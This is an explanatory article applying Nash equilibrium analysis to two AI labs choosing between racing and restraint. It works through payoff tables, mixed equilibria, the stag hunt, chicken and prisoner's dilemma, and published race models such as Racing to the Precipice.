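# Nash equilibria in two-player games between AI labs, and the problem of choosing among several stable outcomes

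## Two AI labs as players in a game

Game theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Companies that build advanced AI, usually called labs, face such decisions. A lab can develop new systems as fast as its money and computers allow, or it can hold back so that safety research keeps up. How well either choice turns out depends partly on what its rivals do. The central concept for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Much of the difficulty arises because one game can have several equilibria.

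Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discussed the problem publicly at Davos in January 2026. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so." In a separate panel with Amodei, he said that a slightly slower pace than the one he predicted might be good for society, though it would take coordination. Amodei, who thought that AI might surpass humans at everything within a year or two, said that he preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator said that they could just slow down, Amodei replied that they could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them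 would be very hard to get. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the meeting, published a transcript.

Later accounts have blurred this exchange. Transformer quoted Amodei's doubt about enforcement without the adversaries it referred to, and so did Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model of two firms that risk a common disaster. Both also credit Amodei with the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world", which the Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) give to Hassabis. The misattribution does little harm, since Amodei had said much the same in his own words. The missing context matters more. His doubt was about China. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, he went on, what remained would be competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work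 out". (Both men have gone on arguing for a slower pace: Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported Hassabis's support for Amodei's proposal that September.)

Two labs under one government can still end up racing, even if both would like to go slower. Amodei treated having both labs under one government as the easy case, and it is easier in some ways.

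### Players, strategies and payoffs

A *player* is a person or group whose behaviour the analysis treats as a single decision. Here the players are two labs, A and B. This is a simplification, because the investors, managers and researchers in a real lab may want different things. The choice of players also affects the conclusion. In his answer, Amodei was hopeful about a game between two companies but doubtful about one between two countries, even though the technology was the same. Fudenberg and Koh remark that the two firms in their model could equally be the United States and China.

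An *action* is something a player can do. Each lab can either *race*, which means developing at full speed, or *restrain*, which means holding development to a pace that safety work can match. Real labs can choose among many speeds and many ways to spend on safety, but two actions are enough to produce the problem of choosing among several stable outcomes.

A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation it might face. If each lab decides only once, a strategy is either a single action or a choice between the two actions with fixed probabilities. In longer games, a strategy can depend on what the rival has done, as in "keep developing until the rival stops, then stop as well." The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model follow strategies of this kind.

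The labs choose *simultaneously*, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Lab A may settle its plans in March and lab B in May, and the choices still count as simultaneous if lab B does not know what lab A decided. Each lab must therefore act on a guess about the other's choice.

A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for one lab, with higher numbers better for that lab. It includes profit and everything else the lab's leaders care about, in proportion to how much they care. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to some 10 billion dollars in 2025, but he also talked about curing cancer and the danger of racing without guardrails. Hassabis said that he had spent his whole career on AI because it could be the ultimate tool for science. If leaders would give up revenue to avoid a catastrophe, their payoffs should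 reflect that. Their payoffs should also reflect any belief that the world will be safer with their lab in front, which pushes towards racing. Harm to people outside the two labs counts only as much as the labs' leaders care about it.

The people at AI labs can be analysed as players in a game even if they are not motivated by money, because the payoffs can represent whatever does motivate them.

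When chance affects the result, the labs compare *expected payoffs*. An expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of 80 and a 50% chance of 0 has an expected payoff of 40. Comparing expected payoffs assumes that a lab would be indifferent between that gamble and a certain 40. To represent a more cautious lab, the payoffs need a smaller gap between a good result and a very good one.

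### A running example

The following example has invented numbers. They make the arithmetic easy, and nobody should read them as estimates of anything.

Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which might be revenue, influence, scientific achievement or some mixture of these. If both race or both show restraint, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it takes a share of 0.8 and its rival gets 0.2. If either lab races, a disaster that leaves both with nothing occurs with probability *d*. If both show restraint, there is no disaster. For now, we assume *d* is 0.5.

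The least obvious of these rules is that one racer endangers both labs. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and the current risk depends only on the more advanced technology. One can think of an unknown threshold that the leading firm may cross. A firm that stops alone therefore does not end the risk. It still profits from what it has already built, though perhaps less as its rival advances.

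Now take the outcomes one at a time.

If both labs restrain, there is no danger and they split the prize, so each gets 50.

If lab A races while lab B restrains, there is a 0.5 probability of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. Lab A's share is worth 80 if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 80 = 40. Lab B's share is worth 20, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 20 = 10. The risk halves the expected value of lab B's share even though lab B restrains.

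If lab B races while lab A restrains, the figures are reversed, with 10 for lab A and 40 for lab B.

If both race, they split the prize equally provided there is no disaster. Each can expect 0.5 × 50 = 25.

In a *payoff table* for this game, each row is one of lab A's possible actions and each column is one of lab B's. Each cell lists lab A's expected payoff, then lab B's, for that pair of actions.

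| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| Lab A races | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

Lab A chooses a row and lab B chooses a column. Neither lab can choose a cell by itself, so we can't assume that they will end up in the best one. The useful comparison for lab A is between the cells in a single column, with lab B's action held fixed.

### What each lab should do

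A lab's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest expected payoff against a given action by its rival. If lab B restrains, lab A gets 50 by restraining and 40 by racing, so its best response is to restrain. If lab B races, lab A gets 10 by restraining and 25 by racing, so its best response is to race. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for lab B.

Lab A's best choice switches because racing adds risk only when the rival is restrained. In that case, racing raises lab A's share from 0.5 to 0.8 but introduces an even chance of losing everything, which outweighs the larger share. If the rival races, the same risk exists whether or not lab A races, and racing raises lab A's share from 0.2 to 0.5.

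Fear of disaster strengthens the case for restraint only where restraint makes disaster less likely. In this game, restraint does not reduce the risk if the rival is racing, so even a very frightened lab would race too. Suppose lab A's leaders regard disaster as far worse than getting nothing, and value it at minus 1,000. Racing against a restrained rival then looks terrible. But if lab B is racing, lab A faces the same even chance of disaster whatever it does, and its expected payoff is still 15 higher if it races.

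That argument depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which is disputable. A second lab at the same level may add little danger if disaster comes from crossing a threshold at the frontier, but two racers are more dangerous than one if it comes from an accident that any lab might have on its own. Suppose that the second racer raises the probability of disaster from 0.5 to 0.75, and that lab A values disaster at minus 100. Against a racing rival, lab A would then expect minus 62.5 from racing and minus 40 from restraint, so it should choose restraint. If lab A instead valued disaster at zero, as in the table, racing would still be slightly better, with an expected payoff of 12.5 compared with 10 for restraint.

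A *dominant strategy* is a best response to anything the rival does, so a lab that has one doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, each firm prefers to keep going regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The game in the table above is of the second kind, so neither lab has a dominant strategy.

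The Davos remarks don't establish which kind of game the executives think they are in. Transformer described them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is dominant although both labs prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Its evidence was that each would like to slow down and none would do so alone, but that is also true of the labs in the table, for whom racing is not dominant. Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't settle the matter either, because accounts of the question he was answering differ. In Transformer's wording, he was asked about a pause that everyone joins. A lab only has to prefer 50 to 25 to say yes to that, and even a lab that would cheat on the pause if it could might agree. In Fudenberg and Koh's wording, he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. The rivals' restraint is then already certain, so a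 yes suggests that he would rather join them than race ahead alone, which in the table means preferring 50 to 40.

Lab A will seldom be certain what lab B will do, so the definition of a best response also covers responses to beliefs about lab B's choice. Suppose lab A thinks there is an 80% chance that lab B will restrain. Restraint then gives lab A an expected payoff of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, and racing gives it 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37, so it should restrain. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, restraint gives it 18 and racing gives it 28, so it should race. Lab A's best response changes with its opinion of lab B, even though the prize, the danger and its own values stay the same.

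## Defining and finding a Nash equilibrium

A lab's best response depends on its guess about the rival's strategy, and that guess may be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, both labs guess correctly, so each lab's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. John Nash defined the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and developed it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). In the 1950 paper, one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that counters itself.

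In symbols, let u_A(a, b) be lab A's expected payoff when lab A uses strategy a and lab B uses strategy b, and let u_B(a, b) be lab B's. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

- u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every strategy a that lab A could use, and
- u_B(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_B(a\*, b) for every strategy b that lab B could use.

Each line varies one lab's strategy and holds the other's fixed. Neither line compares the pair with one in which both labs have changed.

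Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest an announcement test. If both labs announce their strategies at the same moment and neither then wants to reconsider, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

### Finding the pure equilibria

We can find the equilibria in which each lab chooses one action for certain by marking lab A's highest payoff in each column of the payoff table and lab B's highest payoff in each row. Any cell with both payoffs marked is an equilibrium. Here is the running example again, with the marked payoffs in bold.

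| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | **50**, **50** | 10, 40 |
| Lab A races | 40, 10 | **25**, **25** |

Each lab's best response is to do what its rival does, so the two cells with both marks, mutual restraint and mutual racing, are equilibria. In the other two cells, each lab would gain by switching alone. For example, if lab A races and lab B shows restraint, lab A's payoff would rise from 40 to 50 if it switched to restraint, and lab B's would rise from 10 to 25 if it switched to racing.

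Both equilibria are *strict*, meaning that a lab that switched alone would do worse. In a *weak* equilibrium, at least one lab could switch alone without losing anything. One of the examples in Nash's 1951 paper has two players who each get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a weak equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Nash listed it as an example of instability.

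Even a strict equilibrium is stable only against one lab changing its strategy alone. If both labs are racing, each would gain 25 if they switched to restraint together, but the definition does not cover whether they can arrange that. Mutual restraint is more stable because no joint move away from it would benefit either lab.

### Good outcomes, agreements and forecasts

Mutual racing is an equilibrium even though both labs would prefer a different cell, so an equilibrium need not be the best joint outcome. In some games, the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium. In another of Nash's examples, each player gets 1 if both choose their first action. If only one player switches to the second action, that player gets 10 and the other gets minus 10. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the second action, which gives each player minus 1. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The story about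 two prisoners came from Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser.

In that example the second action is dominant for both players. Whenever each player has a dominant strategy, the two strategies form an equilibrium. A game can also have equilibria without dominant strategies. Neither lab in the running example has one, yet the game has two pure equilibria. Nash also pointed out that no equilibrium can include a strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, so one can eliminate such strategies before searching for equilibria.

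An equilibrium can work like an agreement that needs no enforcement. Nash assumed that the players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which an umpire enforces the players' deals. If the two labs agreed to restrain, they would need no umpire, because each would want to keep its word as long as it expected the other to. Players would need an umpire to enforce a deal to choose the first action in Nash's prisoner's dilemma.

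Holt and Roth give the example of American appeals court judges, who tried to get ahead of one another by hiring clerks earlier and earlier, until students were getting offers two years before the job began. A year-long moratorium on hiring ended in September 2003, and Holt and Roth predicted that it would not be enough, because it left the dilemma in place. The same objection applies to a temporary pause in AI development if racing is dominant. The objection is weaker if mutual restraint is already an equilibrium, because a pause might then change what the labs expect of each other, which could be enough.

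An equilibrium may also be a poor forecast of what players will do. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in January 1950 to show this. Holt and Roth report that players in the many experiments since have often cooperated at least to some degree. In other games, behaviour quickly settles into equilibrium. Forecasting from an equilibrium requires assumptions about what the players know of each other's payoffs and reasoning. In the running example, even two perfectly rational labs could end up in either of the pure equilibria.

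### The mixed equilibrium

The running example has a third equilibrium, in which each lab chooses at random. Suppose lab B restrains with probability q. Lab A's expected payoffs are then

- from restraint: 50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q
- from racing: 40q + 25(1 − q) = 25 + 15q.

If one action gave lab A a higher expected payoff, lab A would always choose it. Lab A is willing to mix only if the two payoffs are equal, which requires 25q = 15, or q = 0.6. Both actions then give lab A 34. The game is symmetric, so lab B is willing to mix only if lab A also restrains with probability 0.6. When both labs do so, neither can gain by changing its strategy, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. This method works in general because, as Nash showed, an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses.

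In this equilibrium both labs restrain 36% of the time, both race 16% of the time, and exactly one races the remaining 48%. At least one lab races 64% of the time, and the probability of disaster is 32%. Each lab's expected payoff is more than the 25 it gets when both race and much less than the 50 it gets when both restrain.

The mixed equilibrium is fragile because it is weak. When lab B restrains with probability 0.6, lab A gets 34 whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose 0.6 over any other probability of restraint. If lab A thinks lab B's probability is 0.61, it expects 34.4 from restraint and 34.15 from racing, so it should restrain for certain. If it thinks the probability is 0.59, it should race for certain. Lab B would want to follow either change if it saw it. A slight disturbance therefore pushes the labs towards one of the pure equilibria.

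The mixed equilibrium also responds strangely to changes in the labs' values. Suppose lab A's leaders come to see disaster as worse than getting nothing and value it at minus 20, while lab B's payoffs stay the same. Lab A still restrains with probability 0.6, the value that keeps lab B indifferent, although one would expect lab A to become more cautious. Lab B's probability of restraint falls to about 0.43.

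Poker players randomise so that their opponents cannot predict their moves. The labs have no such motive here, since each would be glad for its rival to know it was going to restrain. Holt and Roth mention that a mixed strategy can also be interpreted as the proportions of a large population that choose each action. For two labs making one decision, it is more natural to interpret the 0.6 as each lab's uncertainty about what the other will do.

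### What Nash proved

Nash's existence theorem states that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In the running example, the 1951 proof starts with any pair of mixed strategies. An action's gain is how much more a lab would expect from that action than from its current mixture, or zero if the difference is negative. The proof adds this gain to the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

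For example, if each lab restrains with probability 0.8, restraint gives 42, racing gives 37 and the mixture gives 41. Restraint has a gain of 1 over the mixture and racing has none, so the new probability of restraint is (0.8 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.9. If each lab instead restrains with probability 0.2, racing has a gain of 2, and the probability of restraint falls to 0.2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.07.

One can draw the two labs' probabilities of restraint as a point in a square. The rule moves each point of the square to another point of the square, and it does so continuously. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer establishes that any such rule leaves at least one point where it was. At that point no action can offer a gain. The reason is that at least one of the actions a lab is using must do no better than its mixture, so that action's own gain is zero. If any other action had a positive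 gain, the scaling would shrink the probability of the action without one, and the point would move. A point that stays put is therefore an equilibrium. (Nash used the rule only as a device for the proof. Nobody needs to believe that labs adjust in this way.)

Nash also proved that a symmetric game has at least one equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and the running example has three.

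Earlier theorists best understood two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the number of equilibria matters less in those games. Nash noted in 1950 that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and that this need not be true of other games. In a zero-sum game, if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. Nash called any game with this second property "solvable". The running example is not solvable in this sense. If lab A restrains with one equilibrium in mind and lab B races with the other in mind, the outcome is not an equilibrium, and lab A gets a payoff of 10.

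Nash gave an example with two pure equilibria, each better for a different player. He remarked, without further explanation, that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them.

### A contest with no pure equilibrium

The existence theorem also leaves open whether any equilibrium is in pure strategies. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, show how a contest between two AI developers can fail to have one. Leaderboards rank language models, in some cases by asking people which of two models' answers they prefer. In the simplest version of the model, each developer chooses how much to invest, and its capability equals its investment x. Investment costs α per unit. A developer's payoff is its probability of winning a comparison minus what it has spent:

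1 / (1 + e^(−τ(x − y))) − αx,

where y is the rival's investment. (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The number τ measures how sharply the evaluator separates the two models. When τ is small, a better model wins only slightly more often than a worse one. When τ is very large, even a tiny lead wins nearly every time.

If τ is greater than 4α, there is no pure equilibrium. The argument eliminates the possibilities in turn.

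A tie can't be a Nash equilibrium. At a tie, each developer wins half the time, and investing slightly more raises its probability of winning at a rate of τ/4 per unit. That is more than the cost α, so each would want to invest more.

In equilibrium, a developer also cannot be behind while investing a positive amount. As it closes the gap, each further unit of investment raises its chance of winning by more than the last, so it would do better either to catch up or to invest nothing.

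The last possibility is that one developer invests x and the other invests nothing. The leader must then get more than 1/2, since it could get 1/2 by investing nothing too. But the trailing developer could invest 2x, which would put it ahead by the same margin, and Raman and colleagues show that this would always leave it better off.

The developers' best responses can form a cycle, as when α = 1 and τ = 8. Against a rival that invests nothing, a developer does best by investing about 0.22, for a payoff of 0.63. This leaves the rival with a payoff of 0.15, so it does better by raising its investment to 0.44. The first developer's best response is then 0.66. Outbidding that would cost the rival more than it could win, so its best response is to drop to zero, and the first developer then does best by returning to 0.22. If they keep responding to each other, the cycle repeats indefinitely.

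The contest still has a mixed equilibrium, even though no pair of fixed budgets would leave both developers content. Nash's theorem covers finite sets of actions, while these developers can invest any amount. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to continuous choices within a bounded range, as long as the payoffs are also continuous. The extension applies here because the developers would never spend more than the whole prize is worth.

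The result depends on constant returns to investment. Raman and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if returns diminish fast enough relative to the curvature of the evaluator's response. In the simple version, if τ is below 4α, an extra unit of investment never pays for itself, so investing nothing is dominant for both players. The paper's data on real leaderboards show that the field has become crowded, though they do not test for cycles. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%.

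### Choices on a dial

When labs choose how much to invest, rather than whether to race or restrain, they have a continuous range of options, so the outcomes can't all be listed in a table. The definition of an equilibrium is the same, but to find one, we draw each lab's *best-response curve*, which shows its best level of investment for every level the rival might choose. An equilibrium is a point where the two curves cross.

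The running example can also be drawn as two best-response curves, with each lab choosing its probability of restraint. Lab A's best response is 0 when lab B's probability is below 0.6, and 1 when it is above. At exactly 0.6, every probability is a best response, so the curve has a vertical step there. Lab B's curve is the mirror image of lab A's. The curves cross where both labs' probabilities are 0, where both are 0.6, and where both are 1, which are the three equilibria already found.

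Modellers disagree about whether AI developers choose from a continuous range or between two options. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose any speed from a complete pause to full racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also uses a continuous range to model effort on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If this effort slows a competitor down, its equilibrium level is lower than would be best for everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead has countries choose between safety and racing, which it argues is more realistic, and finds two strategic situations that it presents as new. It also allows ruin to be worse than losing to a rival, so the two-option choice alone may not explain these situations.

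### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the team's *enmity*, which is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

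Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and suppose both choose safety s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount h, its chance of winning rises by h/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is es × h/μ. The cost arises in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, where its chance of success is now lower by h. The cost is therefore h/2. The two balance when

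s = μ / 2e,

or at full safety if that number is greater than 1. Teams take more precautions when they are less hostile, and also when μ is high, since skimping on safety then gains little compared with differences in capability.

With μ and e both equal to 1, equilibrium safety is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. The teams might get there by repeatedly responding to each other's safety levels. If its rival takes full precautions, a team's best response is a safety level of about 0.82. The best response to 0.82 is 0.70, followed by 0.62 and 0.57, approaching 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet of this kind, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the other. In this case safety can also ratchet upwards. If the rival takes no precautions, the best response is 1/3, and later responses rise towards 0.5. The two best-response curves cross only once,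 so there is only one equilibrium. No safety level is dominant, because the best level depends on the rival's, but the teams still do worse in equilibrium than they would with full safety, getting 0.25 each instead of 0.5.

The report is best known for its result on how information affects the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know every team's capability. For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

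| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when neither knows any capabilities, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team takes risks if the weaker one is close behind. Knowing more is not always worse, since the last row shows that two teams with low enmity can be safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

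Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified this lesson in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending partly on what is revealed. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, which makes disaster less likely.

Other researchers changed the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of rounds in which a participant can skip precautions to move faster. In its baseline version, a setback hurts only the participant that took the risk, whereas a disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* ruins everyone. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) kept the model from *Racing to the Precipice* and added a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits. Losing then matters less,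 which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity.

Bova and colleagues worked mainly with the case in which capabilities are public. In that case the stronger team wins, and Armstrong and colleagues give its safety as Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. If the winner also pledges half its profits to causes that both teams value at 80% of their own success, the formula in Bova and colleagues gives a safety of 0.72.

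The game has other equilibria besides Δ/e. If the stronger team wins any tie in the scores, it will choose the highest safety that still lets it win, which is its rival's safety plus Δ. With the same numbers and no pledge, one equilibrium has the weaker team choosing 0.2 and the stronger 0.4. The weaker team gets a payoff of 0.2 by losing, and it could not get more by cutting its safety enough to win. In another equilibrium, the weaker team takes no precautions and the stronger team chooses 0.2. The weaker team still can't win, and if the stronger team raised its safety at all, it would lose to a team certain to cause a disaster. Every pair in between with the same 0.2 gap is also an equilibrium. The probability of disaster rises from 60% in the first equilibrium to 80% in the second, and both teams prefer the first, which is the only one Armstrong and colleagues reported.

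## How payoffs decide the number of equilibria

The running example has two pure equilibria when the probability of disaster, *d*, is 0.5, but only one when *d* is 0.2 and the prize and shares are unchanged. Mutual restraint is still worth 50 to each lab. With *d* at 0.2, a lone racer expects 0.8 × 80 = 64, a lone restrainer expects 0.8 × 20 = 16, and each of two racers expects 0.8 × 50 = 40. Racing beats restraint by 64 to 50 against a restrained rival and by 40 to 16 against a racing one. Racing is therefore dominant, so in the only equilibrium both labs race and expect 40 each, although mutual restraint would give them 50.

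The labs have the same aims and the same rival in both versions. Only the danger differs, which changes how each lab ranks the four outcomes. That ranking determines the number of equilibria.

### Four games from one example

A symmetric game with two actions has four payoffs. Here the actions are cooperating, which means restraint, and defecting, which means racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the usual letters for the payoffs: R is the "reward" each player gets if both cooperate, T is the "temptation" of being the only one to defect, S is the "sucker" payoff for being the only one to cooperate, and P is the "punishment" each gets if both defect.

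A lab's best response to a restrained rival depends on whether T or R is larger, and its best response to a racing rival depends on whether P or S is larger. The labs prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if R is larger than P. Small changes to the running example produce four well-known games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Change to the example | R | T | S | P | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
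| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | *d* = 0.2 | 50 | 64 | 16 | 40 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | *d* = 0.5, as before | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 | Both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Disaster probability 0.2 with one racer, 0.8 with two | 50 | 64 | 16 | 10 | One races and the other restrains (two ways) |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | *d* = 0.1, and the prize is 150 if anyone races | 50 | 108 | 27 | 67.5 | Both race |

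The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting in the *prisoner's dilemma* requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

In the *stag hunt*, a lab's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though a hare may tempt any of them away. A hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave.

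In *Chicken*, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to hold course if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other holds course. In the lab version, each lab would like to race and expect a payoff of 64 while its rival restrains itself and expects 16. A driver has reason to throw out the steering wheel, conspicuously and as soon as possible, so that the other must give way (Clifton 2020, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*), but they crash if both do it.

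Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium. If lab B restrains with probability q, lab A is indifferent between restraining and racing when 50q + 16(1 − q) = 64q + 10(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. Both labs then race 49% of the time, the overall probability of disaster is about 48%, and each lab's expected payoff is only 26.2. They race so often because a lab whose rival races gets little more from restraining (16) than from racing (10). In Clifton's own numerical example, the loss from a crash is ten times the loss from yielding, and the players crash only 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

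In *deadlock*, racing is dominant and both labs prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The version in the table assumes that fast development enlarges the prize by half, as it might if it brought new medicines and revenue sooner. An agreement to restrain would leave both labs worse off, so they have no reason to make one, though racing may still harm people outside the labs.

Deadlock can be hard to tell from a prisoner's dilemma, since the labs race in both. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race played in rounds, with payoffs in each round of 2.4 for T, 2 for P, 1 for R and 0.6 for S. Each round on its own is a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of loss at the end. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, the game as a whole is a social dilemma, because two players who are always safe expect more in total than two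 who are always unsafe.

### How dangerous racing has to be

Suppose again that the probability of disaster is the same whether one lab races or both do. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if a lab cannot gain by being the only racer, which requires

50 ≥ 80(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.375.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma below 0.375 and a stag hunt above it. At exactly 0.375, mutual restraint is a weak equilibrium.

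Mutual racing is an equilibrium if a lab cannot gain by being the only one to restrain, which requires

50(1 − *d*) ≥ 20(1 − *d*).

This is true for every value of *d*. Even if disaster is 99% likely, a lab expects 0.5 from joining a racing rival and 0.2 from standing aside. In this model, then, news that AI is more dangerous can make mutual restraint stable, but it can never make mutual racing unstable. (If disaster is certain, both numbers are zero and a racing lab has no reason to prefer either action.)

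The boundary also depends on the value of being first. If the lone racer's share is *s* instead of 0.8, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when *d* is at least 1 − 1/(2*s*). This minimum is about 17% for a share of 0.6 and 50% for a share of 1, where a lone racer takes everything.

These thresholds are high because the example treats a disaster as no worse than getting nothing. If the labs instead value a disaster at −D, a lone racer expects 80(1 − *d*) − *d*D, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once *d* reaches 30/(80 + D). That threshold is about 17% if D is 100 and under 3% if D is 1,000. Two people who agree on the probability of disaster could therefore disagree about whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because one of them thinks the labs' leaders mind disaster more.

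As before, the loss from a disaster cancels out for a lab whose rival is already racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a general argument on this. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, a catastrophe harms every player equally. The loss therefore drops out of the condition that determines the equilibrium, so no catastrophe is large enough to deter anyone. The paper presents this as overturning the logic of mutually assured destruction, which holds that a large enough shared disaster should make everyone hold back.

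In the running example, though, D cancels only when the rival races. It counts in full against a restrained rival, which is why it lowers the thresholds above. The argument explains why a race is hard to leave, but it doesn't show that two labs would start one if each expected the other to hold back.

### Why a game has two equilibria

Lab A's gain from switching from restraint to racing differs between the columns. If lab B restrains, the gain is 80(1 − *d*) − 50, which equals 30(1 − *d*) − 50*d*. If lab B races, the gain is 30(1 − *d*). The extra term, 50*d*, is the expected loss from putting a safe half of the prize at risk. It applies only when lab B restrains, because the prize is already at risk if lab B races.

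So lab A gains more from racing when lab B races. Economists call two players' actions *strategic complements* when each player gains more from an action if the other uses it more. Joining a messaging service is like this, because it is worth more to you if your friends have joined. If one player's use of an action lowers the other's gain from it, the actions are *strategic substitutes*.

Strategic complements make several equilibria possible but do not guarantee them. When *d* is 0.2, lab A gains 14 from racing if its rival is restrained and 24 if its rival races. The gain is larger when the rival races, but it is positive in both cases, so lab A races either way. When *d* is 0.5, lab A loses 10 from racing if its rival is restrained and gains 15 if its rival races. Because racing changes from a loss to a gain when the rival races, each lab wants to match the other, and there are two symmetric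 equilibria.

Clifton calls T − R, the gain from racing against a restrained rival, "greed", and P − S, the gain from racing against a racing rival, "fear". The actions are complements whenever fear exceeds greed. Both greed and fear are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, only fear is positive in a stag hunt, and only greed is positive in chicken.

With substitutes, the gain from racing can instead change from positive to negative when the other lab switches from restraint to racing. In the chicken version of the example, lab A gains 14 by racing if lab B restrains and loses 6 by racing if lab B races. Each lab wants to do the opposite of the other, so in each pure equilibrium one lab races and the other restrains. There are still two pure equilibria, but the labs disagree about which is better, whereas in a stag hunt they agree.

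In this example, racing is a strategic substitute, as chicken requires, only if two racing labs are more than twice as likely to cause a disaster as one. Independent accidents don't meet that condition. If each racing lab has a separate 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 36%, which is less than 40%.

Independent accidents can, however, remove the bad equilibrium. Suppose each racing lab causes a disaster with probability *d*, independently of the other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 0.375 and a stag hunt when it is between 0.375 and 0.6. Above 0.6, restraint is dominant, because a lab's own racing adds enough danger to outweigh the larger share it gains, even when its rival races. In the last section, mutual racing remained an equilibrium at any level of danger because we assumed that the second racer adds none.

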